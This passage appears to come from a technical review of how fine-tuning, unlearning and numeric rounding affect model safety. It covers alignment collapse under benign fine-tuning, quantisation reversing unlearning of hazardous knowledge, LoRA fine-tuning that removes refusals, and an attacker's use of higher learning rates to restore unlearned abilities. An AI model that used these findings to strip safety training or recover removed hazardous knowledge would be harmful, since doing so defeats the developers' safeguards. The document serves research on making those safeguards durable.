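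The paper also argues that harmful weight changes are at right angles to the alignment direction. The harmful directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 to the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both figures are close to zero, so the random directions were also nearly at right angles to it, yet noise in random directions usually leaves refusals intact. Being at right angles to the alignment direction therefore can't be what makes a change harmful, and the harmful directions must be a small, unusual subset of those that are. The figure for random directions is also surprisingly high, because two random directions in a space of seven billion weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001. The calculation may have compared smaller pieces of the weights.

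The method built on this idea adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ|ΔW⊥|²

ΔW⊥ is the part of the accumulated weight change at right angles to the alignment direction. Averaged over five mixtures of training data, 4.1% of answers were unsafe with the penalty, compared with 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 83.8% with the penalty and 83.3% without it. The penalty clearly helped preserve safety in these tests, but it also makes the weight changes smaller, which may explain part of the benefit. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the proposed shape of the basin.

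### Safe directions that bend during training

A direction that looks safe at the start of training may not stay safe. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* with the usual argument that fine-tuning should be harmless because safety depends on so few directions that an unrelated update, in a space of billions of dimensions, should almost always miss them. They cite work in which removing 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its safety.

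They first show that this is true of random updates. A few sharply curved directions barely change the effect of a random update, just as they barely change average sharpness. Suppose safety falls off with curvature λ along 100 directions out of a billion and stays flat along the rest. A random update of length η then reduces safety by about 0.00000005λη² on average, while an update of the same length along one of the sensitive directions reduces it by 0.5λη², ten million times as much.

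Training doesn't pick its directions at random, however. Even if the first step avoids every sensitive direction, the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with two weights shows how. Let x be harmless and y be sensitive, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − γxy

Gradient descent moves each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss, so x changes at the rate 1 + γy and y at the rate γx. Both weights start at zero. At that moment only x moves, and a check of the first gradient finds no threat to safety. But as x grows, it starts to pull y along. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about γt²/2. If moving y costs ½λy² in safety, the loss is

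½λ(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, drift into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t² and the loss of safety at least as fast as t⁴, where t is training time. If the loss grows as t⁴, training for twice as long makes it 16 times as large. Such a loss stays very small at first, so a pass-or-fail test of refusals could show a plateau followed by a rapid failure.

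The proof depends on a link between the task and the sensitive directions, represented here by γ. If γ is zero, y never moves. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable only for training runs that meet their conditions, including such a link. They also assume for simplicity that the original model is perfectly aligned, though they say weaker conditions are enough.

Their main practical criticism is of defences that remove the unsafe part of an update using a map of the weights made before training. This criticism may apply less to *AsFT*'s penalty, which acts on the accumulated change at every step and so also resists drift that develops later. But *AsFT*'s alignment direction is also fixed, and the penalty helps only if the drift is mostly at right angles to that direction.

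The sensitive directions may change during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training makes the model flatter with respect to safety, and that benign fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness in the late MLP blocks again. It suggests that the model's internal representations of safety survive, but the later calculation that turns them into a refusal fails. It also disputes the common explanation that a few training examples with conflicting gradients cause the failure. Such examples can be enough to break safety, but safety can also fail without them.

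Curvature also affects how long fine-tuning lasts. In experiments with Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* follows what happens when a fine-tuned model goes back to training on general text. At each step, it splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature:

change in loss ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where Δ is the step, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of curvatures. The curvature part mattered more when the earlier fine-tuning had used a higher proportion of specialised data. A narrowly fine-tuned behaviour may therefore be easier to lose to later training that has nothing to do with it.

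### Edits that grow step by step

Unlearning lets researchers watch a targeted change grow until an ability fails. Proud and Fram used RMU, which pushes activations towards a random direction, to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write programs in Perl. They ran the programs the model wrote for 33 problems, with four attempts at each, so they measured whether the code worked and not just the probability of the right text.

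When the MLP blocks in all 36 layers were edited, the share of attempts that succeeded fell slowly at first from 0.939, then dropped from 0.455 to 0.114 (from 60 to 15 of 132 attempts) between training steps 367 and 373. Editing only layer 6 caused a gradual decline, and the failed programs were still recognisable as Perl. Editing layers 6, 18 and 30 led to the same truncated or empty answers as editing all the layers, while editing layers 4, 7 and 11 caused no steady decline.

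One possible explanation is that changes in many layers compound, since each edited layer receives activations that edits to earlier layers have already disturbed. But the comparison can't show that the number of layers was responsible. It used only one run for each choice of layers, on a small set of problems. Changing the set of layers also changed their position, the number of weights trained and the effective strength of the edit. The results for the two sets of three layers show how much position can matter. Training steps don't measure distance, so these curves don't give plateau widths comparable with those for random noise.

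A larger experiment, with five runs for each choice of layers, gave some support to the difference. In each run, Proud and Fram looked for a point where the model had lost about half its Perl ability but kept its Python, Bash and general text prediction within set limits. They found one in all five single-layer runs, but in at most two of the five runs for each wider edit. When they targeted facts about film directors, at least two runs succeeded for every choice of layers, so the difficulty with wide edits was less marked.

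How abruptly the model lost its Perl ability also depended on the method. In all eight runs with RepNoise, which pushes the target activations towards random noise, the share of the original ability lost jumped in a single step, from 55–64% to 76–93%. With negative preference optimisation, the model had lost only 8–15% of its Perl ability near the point where the probability of correct answers had fallen by the same amount. The probability of correct text was therefore a poor guide to when the model's code would stop working.

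A gradual decline makes it easier to stop at a chosen point, but it doesn't make the removal last. In all five successful single-layer runs, the model regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples.

### Hand-written networks without a plateau

Some networks fail under random noise so small that the direction hardly matters. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models read the source code of unpublished games and write weights for networks to play them, without any training. One group of networks used a fixed design with 57,289 weights. In the other group, the language models also designed the network. Lehmann then added noise and measured the share of new game levels that the networks completed. The noise is relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, so 10⁻⁴ means 0.01%:

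| Networks and weights given noise | No noise | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design, all weights | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Fixed design, non-zero weights only | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Language model's own design, all weights | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

By comparison, Llama 2 could still write fluently with noise 40% as long as its weights. About 97% of the weights written for the fixed design are exactly zero, and most of the damage at the lowest noise level came from disturbing these zeros. A zero means that two units have no connection, so noise adds thousands of faint, unintended connections. The fixed design also applies one block 128 times for each move, so small errors may grow. An error that grew by 10% each time would end up about 200,000 times as large.

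Lehmann trained the networks further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and by the first checkpoint their success had fallen to 0.04. A random change of the same size lowered it to 0.06, so the size of the update was enough to explain the failure, whatever its direction. The tests covered 18 networks for six games, and the networks had worked well on only three or four of the games to begin with.

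Hand-written weights can be made more robust to noise. When Lehmann asked three language models for weights that could withstand noise of 10⁻³, two produced networks that kept most of their success at that level. That is about 10,000 times the noise that halved the success of the standard versions, and the networks' success without noise was only 3 and 8 percentage points lower. PPO still removed most of their success. Its first update was 10 to 100 times larger for these networks than for the standard versions, and a random change of that size did about as much harm.

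## Small updates lost to rounding

Lehmann's hand-written networks lost most of their success when noise changed their weights by about 0.01%. In bf16, the 16-bit format that many released models use, rounding removes a change that small, because the nearest other value to any non-zero weight is at least 0.4% away. A model's behaviour can therefore stay the same as an edit grows because the edit is still too small to change the stored weights.

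### The half-gap rule

Training often keeps weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. bf16 has only 8, so the values it can store lie much further apart. For a weight w between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ in size,

gap = 2ᵉ⁻⁷

Converting a weight to bf16 rounds it to the nearest bf16 value. If the weight is already a bf16 value and an update changes it by less than half the gap to the next one, it rounds back to its original value. Half the gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4%.

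Proud and Fram illustrate the rule with a weight near 0.0123. This lies between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶, where neighbouring bf16 values are 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061, apart, so the weight is stored as 0.012329. Adding 0.00001 gives 0.012339, which rounds back to 0.012329. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.012429, which rounds to 0.012451, so the stored weight changes by 0.000122 instead of 0.0001.

The update of 0.00001 would also have survived on a weight of 0.001, where the gap between representable values is only 0.0000076. Rounding can therefore change the direction of a small edit as well as its size, because it removes changes to large weights but keeps equal changes to small ones.

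Small updates can still change the bf16 weights over many training steps if they accumulate in an fp32 master copy. Four updates of 0.00001 add up to 0.00004, which is more than half the gap, so the next bf16 copy moves by a full gap. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that a single step of reinforcement learning left about 99% of the bf16 weights unchanged, even though about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. The master copy kept the small updates until they were large enough in total to change the bf16 weights.

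Without a master copy, each of the four updates rounds away separately and the weight never changes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) measured this in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Rounding erased between 96.7% and 99.7% of the nonzero updates to its bf16 weights.

Rounding mostly spares large edits. It cancelled fewer than 1% of the changes in Astra's edit to Qwen. It also can't explain the safety basin that Peng and colleagues found, because even their smallest step added noise with about a twentieth of the norm of each layer's weights.

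### Training states and saved copies

Proud and Fram saw this rounding effect while using two gentle unlearning methods to try to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl. During training, they measured how far the likelihood of correct Perl solutions had fallen, then repeated the measurement on saved bf16 copies. The drops there were 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller. The result comes from one run of each method and concerns the likelihood of correct solutions, not whether the model's own programs worked. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

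Rounding also weakened attempts to restore the ability. Proud and Fram retrained a model that had lost its Perl ability, using 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples, and ran the programs it wrote. In the 13 combinations where the model clearly recovered, the share of the recovery that disappeared closely tracked the share of changed weights that rounding reset (rank correlation 0.85). With eight examples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 16-bit model lost 82% of the recovery. At rates of 10⁻⁵ and above it lost almost none, so an attacker can avoid the problem by using a higher learning rate.

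In another test, Proud and Fram fine-tuned small Qwen models with LoRA to stop refusing harmful requests, then merged the LoRA changes into the bf16 weights. Rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended non-zero changes, but in each of the eight comparisons, the number of compliant answers out of 200 changed by at most eight.

One possible reason is that the changes lost to rounding were mostly small. Suppose 60 entries of an update have size 1 and 40 have size 0.1. Losing the 40 smaller entries reduces the update's Euclidean length by only about 0.3%. The number of lost entries therefore doesn't predict how much of the effect is lost.

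In all these comparisons, the models stored in 16 bits also did their calculations in 16 bits, which introduces errors of its own, so the figures don't isolate the effect of storage. A researcher could isolate it by rounding the weights to bf16, loading them back into fp32, and running the rounded and original weights with the same arithmetic.

### Unlearning that quantisation reverses

Many people run models in even coarser formats to save memory. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a step Δ, which a block of weights shares. With N bits,

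Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.16. The step is then 0.00125 with 8 bits and 0.02 with 4 bits, and the weight from the earlier example is stored as follows:

| Update to the weight | bf16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01233 | 0.01250 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01233 | 0.01250 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01245 | 0.01250 | 0.02 |
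| 0.001 | 0.01331 | 0.01375 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.03223 | 0.03250 | 0.04 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that quantisation can undo unlearning. They trained models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantised the models. With unlearning methods that also tried to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

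The scores below show how closely models reproduced the text of the novels, where 100 would be a perfect match. The penalty in the second row keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original's:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
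| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 |

The last row is a useful control because quantisation did not make that model better at reproducing the novels. Two other 4-bit methods, which use sample text to adjust the rounding, gave similar results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning methods use low learning rates and penalties to protect other abilities, so they barely change the weights, and the original and unlearned models become nearly identical when rounded to 4 bits. The side effects of unlearning fit this explanation. Gradient ascent with the penalty lowered the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep from 66.9 to 33.7. Quantisation raised that score to 51.3, close to the quantised original's 50.5, so it seems to have undone this damage as well as the forgetting.

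They also oversimplify when they say that a weight must change by more than the step for the edit to survive. A bf16 weight usually falls between two values of a coarser format, and Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Draw Once* that its starting position affects what a small update does. In the table's 4-bit column, the weight rounds to 0.02, but the boundary with zero is at 0.01. Lowering the weight by 0.003 would change the stored value to 0, while raising it by 0.01 would leave the stored value unchanged.

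Rounding errors partly average out across many weights. If 1,000 weights start evenly spread between rounding levels and each rises by 1% of a step, about ten will jump a whole step, so the average change will be about the same as before rounding. In that case, quantisation makes the edit sparser and noisier but doesn't erase it. A high share of unchanged weights therefore doesn't by itself explain why knowledge comes back.

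Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, report that nearly 83% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model did not change when it unlearned news articles, and over 99.9% stayed in the same 4-bit interval. But each interval was about 0.27 wide, far larger than most weights in such a model, so the second figure would probably be high even after a substantial edit.

Later results on recovery are mixed. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical unlearning updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap in a common 4-bit format. In its main results, quantisation restored only part of the lost accuracy, and in several cases none, although it should have restored nearly all of it if rounding simply erased such updates. On questions about hazardous biology, gradient ascent cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%, and quantisation raised it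 only to 31.0%. The largest recovery was on cybersecurity questions, where Qwen3-8B rose from 27.0% to 40.3%, compared with 53.7% before unlearning.

In tests on Harry Potter text, Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation brought back much of the unlearned knowledge, but Sadhu and colleagues found almost no recovery. The two studies used different models and 4-bit formats, and it isn't clear which difference matters. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports that 4-bit quantisation failed to restore knowledge in models that unlearning had severely damaged.

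One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the modules with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. Gradient ascent with the penalty then scored 16.6 on the novels in full precision and 16.4 in 4 bits. A version of gradient ascent that also trained on other text resisted quantisation too, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Sadhu and colleagues instead enlarged every small change in the chosen layers until it was about as large as the narrowest 4-bit gap. After this unlearning, quantisation lowered Llama's biology score slightly further, from 43.0% to 39.0%. Large changes aren't always necessary. After unlearning with *RepSelect* (2026), a method that selects which representations to change, quantisation recovered at most 0.1 points of answer probability.

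Even switching between two 16-bit formats can weaken unlearning. In *ReLearn* (2025), converting models from float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, to bf16 lowered a forgetting score by 9.7% for models unlearned with gradient ascent and 18.2% for those unlearned with negative preference optimisation.

### Updates lost at export

Rounding can also reverse ordinary fine-tuning when developers convert a model for release. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) examines ternary models, which store each weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. Training adjusts a more precise hidden number for each weight, and the stored −1, 0 or +1 changes only when that number crosses a threshold. The developers' export tools first round the hidden numbers to bf16.

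Suppose a hidden number starts on a bf16 value 0.3 gaps below the threshold, and training raises it by 0.4 gaps. It is now 0.1 gaps above the threshold, so its code changes from 0 to 1 during training. But it has moved less than half a gap, so rounding to bf16 returns it to its starting value, and the exported code is 0 again.

Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B on grade-school mathematics at a low learning rate. Rounding reversed 96.3% of the changes that had turned a zero into a non-zero code, and accuracy fell from 58.8% before export to 0.8% after. Most of this drop came from strict scoring, which counts only answers in the trained format. When they counted the last number in each answer instead, accuracy fell only to 47.1%, which was 23 points higher than before fine-tuning. On another ternary model, BitNet 2B-4T, accuracy fell by 27.5 points under strict scoring but rose by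 7.6 points under the looser rule.

They had chosen the low learning rate to study changes near the threshold. At the rate Falcon-E's developers recommend, which is 160 times higher, rounding reversed only 0.6% of the same kind of change and accuracy hardly moved. At twice the low rate, the exported model scored 6.3 points higher than the training version. Writing the trained codes directly into the released file avoided the reversal and kept accuracy on the mathematics questions the same as before export.

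### Checking the stored edit

An edit should be tested at the precision in which the model will run. An edit that works in the fp32 training state may not have changed the released model, and one that works in bf16 may still fail in a 4-bit copy. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that compression weakens knowledge edits and unlearning, and that applying the same steps in a different order can substantially change the result.

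Before interpreting a flat curve as robustness, researchers should also count how many stored values differ from the original at each step. Sahai and colleagues recommend this check for ternary models before any test of accuracy, since comparing the codes takes only seconds. If almost no values have changed, a flat score doesn't show how the network responds to the edit. If many have changed and the score is still flat, rounding alone can't explain it. Researchers should also record the size of the stored change, because losing 40% of an edit's entries to rounding may reduce its size substantially or hardly at all.

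A count of changed weights should compare stored values exactly, or use a tolerance that scales with each weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns that a fixed tolerance can overstate or understate how many weights have changed. For example, with a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight of 0.001 could move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Using a measure suited to bf16, the paper found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, while 0.6% to 18.8% typically were after supervised fine-tuning.

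Training can change a weight without changing its value in the released file. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that in models with seven to eight billion weights, 26% to 79% of the weights were identical in the bf16 files from before and after training. Some of those weights may have moved by less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values in the fp32 master copy, which developers seldom release.
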